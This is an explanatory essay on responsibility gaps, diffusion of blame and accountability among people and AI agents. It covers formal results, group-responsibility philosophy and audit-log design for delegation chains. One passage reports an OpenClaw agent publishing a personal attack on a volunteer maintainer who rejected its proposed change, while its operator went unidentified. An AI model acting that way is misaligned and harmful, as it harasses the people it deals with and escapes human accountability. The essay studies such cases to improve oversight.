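A designer might worry more about diffusion than about gaps. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures in which people act one at a time and see every earlier move. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If a procedure without diffusion has only two parties, one of them can force any result from the start, because the two are in effect competing to become dictator first, and one side always has a winning strategy in such a contest.

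An elected dictatorship can still diffuse responsibility. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Yet Congress was a dictator from the beginning, because it could have decided the outcome alone, either by rejecting the bill or by passing it and then overriding the veto. The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the US Constitution, avoided this diffusion by having no President to veto bills.

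A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but the theorem does not cover it because people vote at the same time. It is also not much of a solution, since the reviewers' secret vote avoids diffusion only because nobody is ever responsible.

Two earlier results concern a different kind of procedure, in which everyone votes simultaneously on several criteria. Suppose three people assess a job candidate on three criteria, and each thinks she fails a different one. Each would reject her, but she passes every criterion by two votes to one and gets the job. One voter can rarely guarantee anything in such a vote, so the test in these studies is whether a voter failed to take the most effective action available.

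Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018 that such a procedure must be a dictatorship if it has no gap and no "fragmentation". Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different aspects of the decision. In 2022, Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a gap under a definition based on best efforts, without referring to dictators. Naumov and Tao's theorem covers many more procedures, including those with several stages, but uses a stricter test of what someone could have prevented. Whether a committee needs a dictator to avoid a gap therefore depends heavily on which test is used.

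### Not knowing which action would help

The theorem assumes that everyone can see what has happened so far. Naumov and Tao use drawing straws to show what goes wrong without this assumption. Alice hides a long straw and a short one in her hand, and Bob picks one. Under the basic definition, Bob is responsible for losing because he could have picked the winning straw, even though he didn't know which one it was.

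Naumov and Tao therefore require that the party know how to force the opposite result. Roughly, the same action must work at every point the party can't tell apart from the current one. This requirement leads to two kinds of dictator. An epistemic dictator knows how to force either result, while a semi-epistemic dictator knows how to force one and can force the other but may not know how.

A procedure is gap-free if every path has an epistemic dictator, but some gap-free procedures don't meet this condition. Every gap-free procedure has at least a semi-epistemic dictator on each path, but a procedure can meet this weaker condition and still have a gap. Suppose Bob can also concede without drawing a straw. He is then a semi-epistemic dictator, because he knows how to lose and has a way to win. But if he draws the wrong straw, there is a gap because nobody knew how to prevent his loss.

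### How long the check takes

Shi (2023) found in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* that the time needed to check a procedure grows in proportion to the number of points in its tree. The reviewers' open vote has only 15 points, so a person could check it by hand. With 100 reviewers, the tree would be far too large to write out, even though the voting rule still fits on one line.

Jiang and Naumov consider procedures in which each party acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. They measure the difficulty of checking such a procedure for gaps relative to the length of the formula. Checking is easier when the procedure is given as an explicit tree, but only because writing out the tree already takes an enormous amount of work.

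| Property to check | Difficulty when the input is a formula |
|---|---|
| Gap-free | Π₃-complete |
| Diffusion-free | Π₂-complete |
| Both gap-free and diffusion-free | Π₂-complete |

Each number is the count of alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" in a problem's definition. A procedure is gap-free if, for every harmful combination of actions, there is a party with another action that would have avoided the harm for every choice the later parties might have made, which makes three layers. To rule out diffusion, a program must show that at least one of any two parties lacked such an action. This takes two layers, because for every action that party might have taken, there is a response from the later parties that leads to harm. An NP problem has one layer. No known method quickly solves all problems of any of these three kinds.

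Checking for both properties is, surprisingly, easier than checking for gaps alone, because exactly one party must be responsible for each harm when both hold. Once someone with the power to guarantee safety has acted, nobody who acts later can have any influence over the result, or they might be responsible too. The program therefore doesn't have to consider how later parties might respond, which removes one layer from the check.

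### Giving the votes to different people

A failed check doesn't show the designer how to repair the procedure. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, keep the tree as it is and change who controls each decision so that at least k parties are responsible for every harmful outcome, which they call k-oversight. A procedure with no gap for harmful outcomes has 1-oversight. Unlike Jiang and Naumov, who treat several responsible parties as a problem, Mohsen and Naumov treat them as a safeguard, because with 2-oversight one unreliable AI agent can't cause harm unless another party also lets it happen.

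They prove that if any division of the decisions achieves k-oversight, then some division among just k parties does too. Their algorithm finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the written-out procedure. It numbers each decision point by roughly how many separate mistakes it would take from there to make harm unavoidable. It then assigns all the points numbered 1 to one party, those numbered 2 to another, and so on.

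For the reviewers' open vote, the starting point has the number 2. This means the votes can be divided so that two reviewers are responsible for every loss, but not so that three are. In the algorithm's solution, one reviewer casts the first vote and, if that is an objection, the second vote as well. The other reviewer casts every remaining vote that still matters. Each can stop the payment whatever the other does, so both are responsible for any loss.

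In effect, each of the two has a veto. The third reviewer could still have noticed something the others missed, but the method doesn't count this as a benefit because it measures only what people have the power to do.

### Who could have prevented the gap

When nobody could have prevented a harm, we may still be able to ask who could have prevented the gap. Shi's example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. He sought clemency in 2014. The Governor supported him but could grant clemency only if the state's clemency board recommended it, and the board had made clear that it would refuse. Legislators then introduced a bill that would let the Governor decide alone.

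If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had refused clemency, nobody would have been counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison. Shi also considers responsibility for "seeing to" a result. This requires that someone could guarantee the result from the start, kept that ability throughout and took the step that removed the last alternative. In a procedure with two parties who take turns, at least one of the two kinds of responsibility always applies. This procedure has three parties, and neither kind applies because the legislature could have taken the decision away from the board.

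The legislature could have prevented the gap by passing the bill, since the Governor would then have been responsible for the result. Shi calls this higher-order responsibility. The board has it too, because it could have recommended clemency and left the decision to the Governor. In reality, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

When the three reviewers vote openly and all approve, both firms' agents have second-order responsibility for the loss, because either could have prevented the gap. If firm A's agent had objected, firm B's agent and the officer would have been responsible for any loss. If firm B's agent had objected, the officer would have been responsible. The officer could not have prevented either the loss or the gap.

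A gap can remain at the second order, and we can then ask who could have prevented that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once in a fixed sequence and the harm was avoidable, someone is responsible by order n. Three orders are therefore enough for the reviewers, whereas Shi's more general theorem guarantees only that seven are enough. Checking a formula for gaps up to order d is Π_{2d+1}-complete, so each additional order adds two more layers.

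Jiang and Naumov prefer this approach to blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Suppose three factories decide in turn whether to dump waste in a river, and any one load would kill the fish. The first holds back and the other two dump. The smallest group that could have saved the fish contains both polluters, but only the second factory has second-order responsibility, because if it had held back, the third would have been responsible for any harm. The method doesn't always identify a single party, though, since it identifies two when all the reviewers approve.

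Higher orders don't help with the original secret vote, because no reviewer could guarantee avoiding the gap. They do help if the model includes the manager who chose the voting rule. She is responsible for the gap because she could have let one objection stop a payment, which would have made all three reviewers responsible for any loss. Shi makes a similar point about rule-setting bodies and managers who assign tasks, and this seems to be the most useful application of the idea.

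### Testing the definition

Counterfactual responsibility sometimes picks out the wrong person. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to stop in time. The uncle could have guaranteed no collision by driving on, so by this definition he is responsible and the lorry driver is not.

Most people would want to know why the lorry was so close. The model begins when the light turns yellow, by which time the lorry driver has no useful choice left. If it began a minute earlier and included an option to keep a safe distance, he would be responsible too. The uncle would still be responsible, because the definition doesn't take into account that drivers are supposed to brake at a yellow light.

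The definition can also be too lenient, because it counts only guaranteed prevention. It treats a reviewer whose objection would have had a 99% chance of stopping the payment the same as one whose objection would have been useless. Other definitions relax this requirement.

- Best effort: Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who vote in secret on whether to spare a cat and all vote to kill it. Nobody could have saved the cat alone, but a vote to spare it could only have helped. Each is responsible for not casting that vote.
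- Removing the last chance: a party is responsible if its action eliminated the last possibility of a safe ending. At most one party can do this when people act in turn.
- Holding some choices fixed: Mu and Najib ask whether a party could have made a difference given what some of the others actually did, instead of requiring it to succeed whatever they did.

Baier and colleagues' causal version of responsibility also keeps the other parties' strategies fixed. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports that a causal model can be translated into a tree in which this version matches the but-for test exactly. A designer who prefers this version therefore faces the same problem again, that no single approval was decisive.

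The table shows who is responsible when all three reviewers approve.

| Definition | Secret vote | Open vote in order |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed prevention | Nobody | Nobody |
| Removing the last chance | Nobody | Firm B's agent |
| Preventing the gap | Nobody | Both AI agents |
| Best effort | All three | Not defined |

The best-effort answer is closest to what most people would say about the secret vote. It leaves no gap whichever way the vote goes, and it doesn't need a dictator. But it works only when everyone acts once and at the same time. Mohsen and Naumov say it isn't clear what a best effort would be in a procedure with several steps, and most work that people share with AI agents has several steps.

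Another option is to accept that no individual is responsible and look for a group that is. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) does this for parties moving through a shared space, where several together may restrict someone's options although none does so alone. Its algorithm searches for the smallest groups that have this effect. This fills the gap, but the group's members can still blame one another.

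### The person with the final say

Firm C might respond by letting its officer see the two AI agents' votes and then decide alone. On paper this is ideal, because only the officer, a human, is responsible for every outcome. She can force either result, so there is no responsibility gap, and responsibility isn't diffused because neither agent can force a result.

In practice, she may have hundreds of orders to approve each day and no time to open the invoices. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its makers.

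The definition for people with limited information captures part of the problem. Suppose the officer can't tell a faulty order from a valid one. If the designer counts only lost payments as harm, she is responsible for a loss because she knew she could prevent it by stopping every payment. If the designer counts a wrong decision of either kind as harm, she is in the same position as Bob with the straws. One of her two options is right, but she doesn't know which, so the gap returns.

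Recent evidence on whether people blame the nearest human is mixed. In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% thought he had failed in his duty of care. The figure was 50% when an AI system had missed the bleed too, which was not a significant difference, and 73% when the AI had found it and he had overruled it.

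In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to a driver who had reached for a dropped phone while using Tesla's Autopilot, and 33% to Tesla. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, some participants blamed the developer most. These results suggest that people don't automatically put all the blame on the operator. But the radiologist could have examined the scan more carefully and the driver could have watched the road, so neither case tests Elish's main concern about people who had no real chance to intervene.

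A firm can test whether its officer is able to catch faulty payment orders before relying on her to do so. It could mix known faulty orders into her normal workload, with the payments disabled, and count how many she stops. If she misses nearly all of them, the designer should not list "notice the fault and object" in the decision tree as something she can do. Either she needs more time and access to the invoices, or whoever decided that she could manage without them is responsible.

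## When individual shares do not add up to the whole

The Shapley value can always divide a group's blame into shares that add up to the total, because its efficiency axiom requires this. But the shares add up whether or not the members deserve them. If a group of three reviewers can be to blame when none of them is individually, giving each a third of the blame is only a convention for dividing the total.

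The traditional view is that individual shares of responsibility must add up to the whole. Lewis (1948) held in *Collective Responsibility* that "responsibility belongs essentially to the individual" and that nobody can be morally responsible for someone else's conduct. On this view, blaming a company is at most shorthand for blaming some of the people in it.

### The tennis club

The philosopher D. E. Cooper argued for the opposite view in a 1968 paper, also called *Collective Responsibility*, with the example of a tennis club that has to close. The committee tried hard, and the members paid their subscriptions promptly and did their best to be friendly. But the friendliness felt artificial, the social events were miserable, and people stopped coming. Someone who knew the club might blame it for closing without being able to name anyone who failed to do what was expected.

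Cooper compares two ways in which a description of a whole can relate to its parts. A stamp collection is old because each stamp is old, but a stew can be delicious although none of its ingredients is. He thinks responsibility sometimes works in the first way and sometimes in the second. In his example, a club fails despite having decent courts and finances. He accepts that a detailed enough description of the members might imply that the club would fail, but argues that this description need not include blame for any of them, because we judge clubs and people by different standards. The club was below standard because most clubs with decent courts and finances survive, but a member can hardly be expected to show spirit when the club has none.

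To make this argument, Cooper has to give up the principle that a party is responsible only if it could have avoided the outcome. Most of the formulas so far depend on that principle. He gives it up for individuals too, arguing that an unskilled driver can be responsible for a crash he could not have avoided, because most drivers would have avoided it. An analyst who agreed with Cooper would have to compare the club with similar clubs instead of asking what it could have done differently.

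In a 1969 reply with the same title, Downie agreed that in one sense we cannot analyse a group's responsibility in terms of its members' responsibility, but he denied that this is moral responsibility. The reply seems right about the tennis club, which wronged nobody by closing, but it is less convincing when a company's habits kill people.

### Companies as responsible parties

The strongest case for group responsibility concerns organisations. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) builds on his earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit and gives the example of the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. This was partly because the law focused on individual guilt and did not treat the company as something that could itself be responsible.

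List warns against a tempting shortcut. Even if blaming only individuals leaves gaps, and gaps are bad, it doesn't follow that a group must be responsible. If an unforeseeable mix of pedestrians causes a stampede and nobody behaved badly, there may simply be no responsibility to assign. A group therefore has to qualify in its own right, by meeting three conditions:

- Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgments.
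- Information: it has, or could reasonably get, the information it needs to make those judgments.
- Free choice: it has enough freedom and control over what it does.

List argues that a company can meet all three. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals, and if we can't explain their behaviour any other way, we have a provisional reason to think they really are agents. A company also needs procedures for making moral judgments and following them, and whether it has these depends on how it is organised. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions whether companies are agents by asking whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's account with an evolutionary one in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

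Firm C might qualify under List's conditions, since it can investigate its own payment process and change it. The three reviewers probably don't, because although they share a voting rule, they have no common goals and no way to reconsider the rule.

List argues that a company's action is not an action of its members, just as a person's action is not an action of her muscles. This answers the objection that a company acts only through its members, so its responsibility must pass to them. Members are responsible for the parts they knowingly played in carrying out a decision, authorising it or designing the organisation, but these responsibilities may not add up to the company's.

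List supports this with a court case that has the same structure as the example of the job candidate whom every assessor would have rejected. A defendant is liable only if he did a certain act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Three judges each reject a different point, so none thinks he is liable. But each point has a two-to-one majority, so a court that votes point by point finds him liable. If people are responsible only for outcomes they voted for, nobody is responsible for the verdict.

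The court case rules out one way of dividing responsibility, but not the causal methods. Each point passed by a single vote, so any judge could have reversed the verdict by changing one answer, and all three pass even the but-for test. For votes with wider margins, List suggests the NESS test. However, the causal methods can't establish fault. If the verdict was wrong but each judge answered every question carefully and honestly, all three helped to cause it but none deserves blame.

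### AI systems as responsible parties

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to machines. An AI system can also have something like beliefs and goals and act on them. List suggests that a company is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. He argues that a sufficiently autonomous AI system is a new agent. Its designers may be responsible for how they built or tested it, but not automatically for everything it does. If it could make moral judgments and follow them, it might be responsible itself.

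Mathematical results support the case for groups by showing that a group cannot always follow its majority on every connected issue and remain consistent. List acknowledges that he has no such result for AI, but he thinks he doesn't need one, because people only influence an AI system from outside, as parents influence a child. A company's beliefs depend entirely on its members and its rules, so it is more tempting to reduce its responsibility to that of its members.

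Critics doubt that present systems meet the first condition. Goetze points out that they have no sensitivity to moral reasons and cannot feel bad about wrongdoing, and compares blaming them to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped. Buddeberg reports in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* that most philosophers in this debate still think AI systems lack something moral actors need. A further problem is whether a group that contains both people and machines can be blameworthy. David Storrs-Fox discussed this question in the opening talk of the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

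These disagreements determine who can appear in the calculation at all.

| View | Possible bearers | Who this could include in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Individual people | The officer, and staff at all three firms |
| Cooper | People and groups, even informal ones | Also the three reviewers as a group |
| List and Pettit | People, and organisations that meet the three conditions | The officer, staff and the firms themselves |
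| List on AI | The same, plus AI systems that meet the conditions | Also the two AI agents, if they could make moral judgments |

Adding a party changes everyone else's shares. Suppose the company that runs the approval process could have prevented the loss on its own by having software compare every order with its invoice. If we add the company to the three reviewers, it gets a Shapley share of 1/2, and each reviewer's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6 even though the reviewers' conduct has not changed. Adding an AI agent that can't bear blame is worse, because its share goes to something that can't pay compensation or feel regret.

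### An impossibility theorem

The arguments so far depend on judgments about clubs and ferries. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that some groups of people and AI systems leave responsibility that nobody can bear. They require any division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: a party can have a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
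- Foreseeability Bound: a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given that party's action and information.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one party's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a mixed loop, a chain of influence that includes at least one person and one AI system and returns to where it started. The reviewers' secret vote has no loop. The reviewers would form one if firm A's agent sent its findings to firm B's agent, which made a recommendation to the officer, whose comments then went back to firm A's agent.

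Tibebu and Shemtaga also need a measure of how independent each AI system is. Its executive autonomy is the probability that it does something its human supervisor would not have approved. Its epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains once we know the supervisor's beliefs. The product of the two is its compound autonomy. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI system in the loop, and let n be the number of parties in the smallest mixed loop. The proof has three steps:

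1. The loop produces at least one kind of outcome that only its n members can affect. By Attributability, only they can have shares in it.
2. No member can assign this outcome a probability above 1 − Λ, because so much of the AI systems' reasoning is hidden from the others. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share exceeds 1 − Λ, and the total is at most n(1 − Λ).
3. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if n(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which happens when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

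With three parties, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If compound autonomy is 0.8, each party can bear at most 0.2. Together they can bear 0.6, which leaves 0.4 unassigned if the two AI agents can bear responsibility. If only the officer can, 0.8 is unassigned.

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through an invented trading system with a smallest loop of three and a compound autonomy of 0.621, just below the threshold for a loop that size. Raising its autonomy to 0.7 leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. They conclude that a designer can allow AI systems more autonomy by avoiding small loops, and that a system with no mixed loops always permits a satisfactory division.

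### Where the proof fails

The second step contains a mistake. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each party has little information about the outcome, and infer that each party must assign it a low probability. But information measures how much the evidence changes an estimate, not how high the estimate is. Someone who has seen no forecast can still rightly expect a dry day in the desert. One of the bounds in their appendix includes the outcome's prior probability (how likely it was before anyone learned anything), but the final bound omits it.

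Suppose the loop lets through 90% of faulty orders, and would let through 85% if any one party were more careful. A party that knows nothing about the others' reasoning can still put the probability that a faulty order causes a loss at 0.9. Each party's share is then capped at 0.9, and the three caps add up to 2.7, so each party can take a share of 1/3. If the minimum share is no more than 1/3, these shares satisfy all four axioms even when compound autonomy is 0.8, so the theorem is false as stated.

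Restricting the argument to unlikely outcomes does make the axioms conflict, but the conflict has little to do with loops or AI. If a loss had a prior probability of 0.1 and nobody learned anything more, the caps would add up to 0.3, leaving 0.7 unassigned. The same problem arises when a drunk driver runs a one-in-1,000 risk of killing someone, and does. The Foreseeability Bound limits his share to 0.001, while Completeness requires it to be 1 because nobody else was involved. This case has one person, no machine and no loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say a satisfactory division always exists when there is no loop.

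The driver's case also suggests that the Foreseeability Bound is wrong. Foresight matters to responsibility, but it is more natural to ask whether a party should have foreseen the danger than to use its probability as a ceiling. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the ceiling partly by citing legal work on making liability proportional to the probability that the defendant's act caused the harm. That probability is different from the one in the bound, because after the crash we can be certain that the driver caused the death, however unlikely the death was when he set off.

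Completeness can also be questioned. Neither Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility nor Kiener's account requires the shares to add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring the shares to add up only to some fraction γ, which changes the threshold to 1 − γ/n. With three parties and γ set to 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.83, so a loop with compound autonomy of 0.8 no longer exceeds it. They also note that the impossibility disappears if a share requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome, a rule they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics.

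Their simulations cannot settle any of this. They generated 3,000 artificial groups of five people and five AI systems, with random levels of autonomy and random connections, and calculated the unassigned responsibility from the formula 1 − n(1 − Λ). The result was always positive above the threshold and zero below it, because the threshold is the point at which the formula becomes positive. The simulations did not calculate what any party would have predicted, so they could not reveal the mistake in the second step. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the simulations test only the model's internal consistency, and that testing it on real systems would require measuring those systems' autonomy.

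They also claim that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. But by their definition, transparency that lets a supervisor predict an AI system's beliefs lowers the system's autonomy, so transparency can help even within their model.

### Unaccountable by arrangement

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without a theorem in *No One to Blame*. They argue that some arrangements contain nobody who could be held to account, although researchers usually treat missing accountability as an obstacle to remove. They call this unaccountability "constitutive" because the arrangement itself rules out accountability.

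Researchers analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI specialists, and identified 20 conditions that can weaken accountability. Some are structural, such as a supply chain in which each company can point to another. Others come from the technology, such as an AI system that acts faster than people can check it. A third kind comes from beliefs and incentives, such as the claim that AI is too complex to govern. Two conditions appeared only in the interviews, and one was that people building AI systems often didn't know which standards applied to them.

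Nguyen and colleagues turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, using three public sources. They found 17 of the 20. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to a widely used programming library, then published a personal attack on the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The agent had a human-looking identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

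A score of 17 out of 20 is hard to interpret. Some of the questions, such as whether the AI system is a legal person, would get the same answer for a system with a careful and easily identified owner. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case. And an operator nobody has found yet can still be responsible, so the incident may show that the responsible person is hard to identify more than that there isn't one.

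The paper's most useful distinction is between conditions that are easy to remove and those that are hard or impossible to remove. A company can fix some by naming a responsible person and keeping better records. Others require new laws or different commercial incentives, which those who benefit from the present arrangement will resist. Only a few are impossible to remove, such as a machine's inability to experience punishment. The paper introduces the idea with the phrase "unachievable regardless of effort", but this applies to most of the conditions only while the present arrangement lasts.

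### Too many people to answer

Kiener's claim that AI produces an abundance of responsibility seems to contradict all this. His claim depends on the obligation to explain oneself, which he calls strict moral answerability. A person has this obligation if she caused or contributed to the harm and already had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if she could not have foreseen the particular accident.

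Kiener's argument starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it requires. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but cannot should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener thinks answering the family's questions is part of the next best thing the lorry driver can do.

All three reviewers had an obligation to guard against bad payments. Each contributed to the loss under the NESS test, though not under every causal test. The engineers who built the two agents and the managers who set them to work may also have to answer for the loss. Answerability has no total to divide among these people, because each person either is answerable or is not. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's obligation to explain but doesn't remove it.

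Under one theory, 0.4 of the responsibility for a harm can therefore go unassigned, while under another a dozen people are answerable for the same harm, because the theories measure different things. Kiener's critics can reply that even when many people explain their part in a harm, they may still bear too little blame for it. He answers that once a society has a fair system for making people explain themselves, it is unclear why it would also need someone to blame for every harm. This is plausible when a grieving family wants to know what happened, but less helpful to a company that has lost $900,000 and wants to know who will pay.

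An abundance of responsibility also creates a dilemma, because questioning everyone who contributed is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer. A manager who takes responsibility gives other people permission to hold her answerable, so choosing her is not unfair to her.

### Closing the gap in advance

One remedy is to make the organisation responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning shares to coalitions as well as individuals, so that the loop as a whole could bear the missing 0.4, but they leave the details to later work. The company that built the loop is a more obvious candidate, because it could have built the loop differently. Their model leaves the company out because it assumes that no one outside the loop can affect the outcome.

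That company can also foresee more than its reviewers can. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, a reviewer has little reason to expect a loss from the order in front of her. But if the company makes 10,000 payments a year and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one loss that year is over 99.99%, though the company can't predict which payment will go wrong.

Holding a company responsible works only if the company can respond. List therefore proposes that powerful organisations in high-risk businesses should receive a licence only after showing that they meet the conditions for responsibility. A ferry company that could not show this would not have been allowed to carry passengers. If a licensed company did wrong, a court could fine it or restrict its operations, and individuals would still answer for their own roles.

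Another remedy is to decide in advance who will be responsible. List would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if they could act as moral agents, or if some person or company had agreed to take on their liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that the first option is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. He thinks the second works only if we already have sound rules for holding groups responsible, in which case AI needs no special rules. The objection seems right, but the agreements can still be useful. If firm C has promised to cover any loss, the supplier knows whom to approach, whether or not firm A's agent counts as a moral agent.

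Goetze worries that rules imposed by lawyers or professional bodies would be arbitrary, so he looks for a basis for responsibility in ordinary morality. He argues that developers have a special connection to the systems they design and so ought to take responsibility for the harm those systems cause, even when they are not to blame.

An advance agreement can create a duty to pay or explain, but it cannot make someone a cause of the harm or give them control they lack. Among their 20 conditions, Nguyen and colleagues list "nominal responsibility", in which the person formally responsible has no authority to intervene. Naming firm C's officer would make the shares add up to 1 on paper, but if she can't stop a payment, the choice violates Attributability. In that case, the firm should name someone with the authority to switch the agents off.

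## Recording who did what and on whose instructions

Naming a responsible person in advance helps only if an investigator can later find out what that person and everyone else did. These facts were given in the calculations so far, but in a real case she would have to get them from logs, which engineers usually design for finding software faults.

| To work out | An investigator needs to know |
|---|---|
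| Whether an act caused the loss | Who acted, and which inputs the act depended on |
| How much blame a party deserves | What it had seen when it acted, and what the alternatives would have cost |
| Whether anyone could have prevented the loss | Which actions were open to each party, and in what order they moved |
| How much blame a group deserves | Which parties could have reached one another |
| Who stands behind an AI agent | Who gave the instruction, and what authority came with it |

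An ordinary log might show that firm A's agent approved the order at 14:02, but it would rarely hold much of the rest.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a manager at firm A tells its agent to compare every payment order with the invoice. The agent passes the comparison to a helper agent that another company runs. The helper sends the invoice to an outside service that reads bank details from scanned documents. The service can't read the scan and returns an empty result. The helper then reports that it found no mismatch, and firm A's agent approves the order.

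| Whose log | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | The manager's instruction and the agent's approval | That the approval relied on the helper's report |
| The helper's company | A call to the service and a report of "no mismatch" | Who asked for the comparison, and that the result was empty |
| The outside service | A request from the helper's account and an empty result | What the request was for |

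Firm A's log makes it look as though its agent never checked the invoice. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the log records a second agent's call to an outside service but not that a first agent began the task. An investigator can therefore see which agent acted last but not on whose behalf it acted.

They also show that one missing field can matter more than many missing events. Suppose firm A lets its agent approve an order only after a successful comparison. An auditor could find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. If no entry has a field for the result of the comparison, the auditor will always find the record insufficient, however many events the log contains.

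### Rebuilding the chain

Each agent first needs an identifier. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes giving one to every agent and human participant. A company may run many copies of the same agent, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats each running copy as a separate agent because it has its own context. The identifier should therefore specify the copy as well as the product. It should also be traceable to a person or company. Otherwise, an investigator may know the agent's name but not who is behind it, as happened for a week with the OpenClaw agent.

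The next step is authenticated delegation, in which whoever passes on a task also passes on a signed permit stating what the recipient may do. Nian and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Tobin South and colleagues for permits that software can check. In Tomašev and colleagues' version, each party can add restrictions before passing a permit on. For example, the manager might let firm A's agent read all invoices, and the agent might let the helper read only this one. The permits show whose authority the helper was using, but not what the helper did.

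To record what each party did, Tomašev and colleagues want every participant to sign its messages. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, so the sender can't easily deny the message later. A signature doesn't show what the sender relied on, though, and Nian and colleagues point out that ordinary traces don't show this either. Each message could therefore cite the messages it acts on:

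1. The manager tells firm A's agent to compare the order with the invoice.
2. Firm A's agent asks the helper for the comparison, citing message 1.
3. The helper asks the service to read the invoice, citing message 2.
4. The service returns an empty result, citing message 3.
5. The helper reports no mismatch, citing message 4.
6. Firm A's agent approves the order, citing messages 1 and 5.

An investigator, or a program that attributes failures automatically, can now trace the approval to the empty result in two steps. But senders report their own citations, so the helper could leave out message 4 or cite a message it had ignored. Software could instead cite everything in the model's context, but that might mean hundreds of messages, most of them irrelevant.

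Finally, the messages need a record that nobody can quietly alter. Nian and colleagues rank records on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: each entry also contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

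A company that holds both the record and the signing key could still rewrite everything and sign it again, so someone outside the company should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. A signature also doesn't show that an entry is true, or that an old record was unaltered before it was signed.

Tomašev and colleagues found only some of these features in the protocols agents commonly use. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, makes uniform logging easier but doesn't support long chains of delegation. A2A, which carries messages between agents, has no standard place for a chain of signatures. AP2, a payment protocol, provides an audit trail and signed permission to spend money, but no way to check the quality of the work.

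### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record attributes actions. For each relevant action, they list the true chain of parties, from whoever acted back to whoever gave the original instruction. They then count how many parties an auditor can recover before the first gap.

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

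attribution chain depth = total number of parties recovered / all relevant actions

The original logs in the example give these figures:

| Action | True chain | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The service reads the invoice | Service, helper, firm A's agent, manager | 2 of 4 |
| The helper reports no mismatch | Helper, firm A's agent, manager | 1 of 3 |
| Firm A's agent approves | Firm A's agent, manager | 2 of 2 |

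Completeness is 1/3 because a single missing handover breaks two of the three chains. Depth is (2 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.67. If the helper's company had recorded who asked for the comparison, completeness would rise to 1 and depth to 3, because firm A's log contains the rest.

Calculating either measure requires knowing the true chain, so the measures are better suited to testing a logging system than to investigating a loss. They also suit delegation better than voting, where several parties contribute side by side. In such cases, Nian and colleagues say that an auditor should recover the network of influences instead of a chain, but they give no formula for this. Even a completeness of 1 shows only who was involved. Systems such as Audita also compare conduct with duties that the parties registered beforehand.

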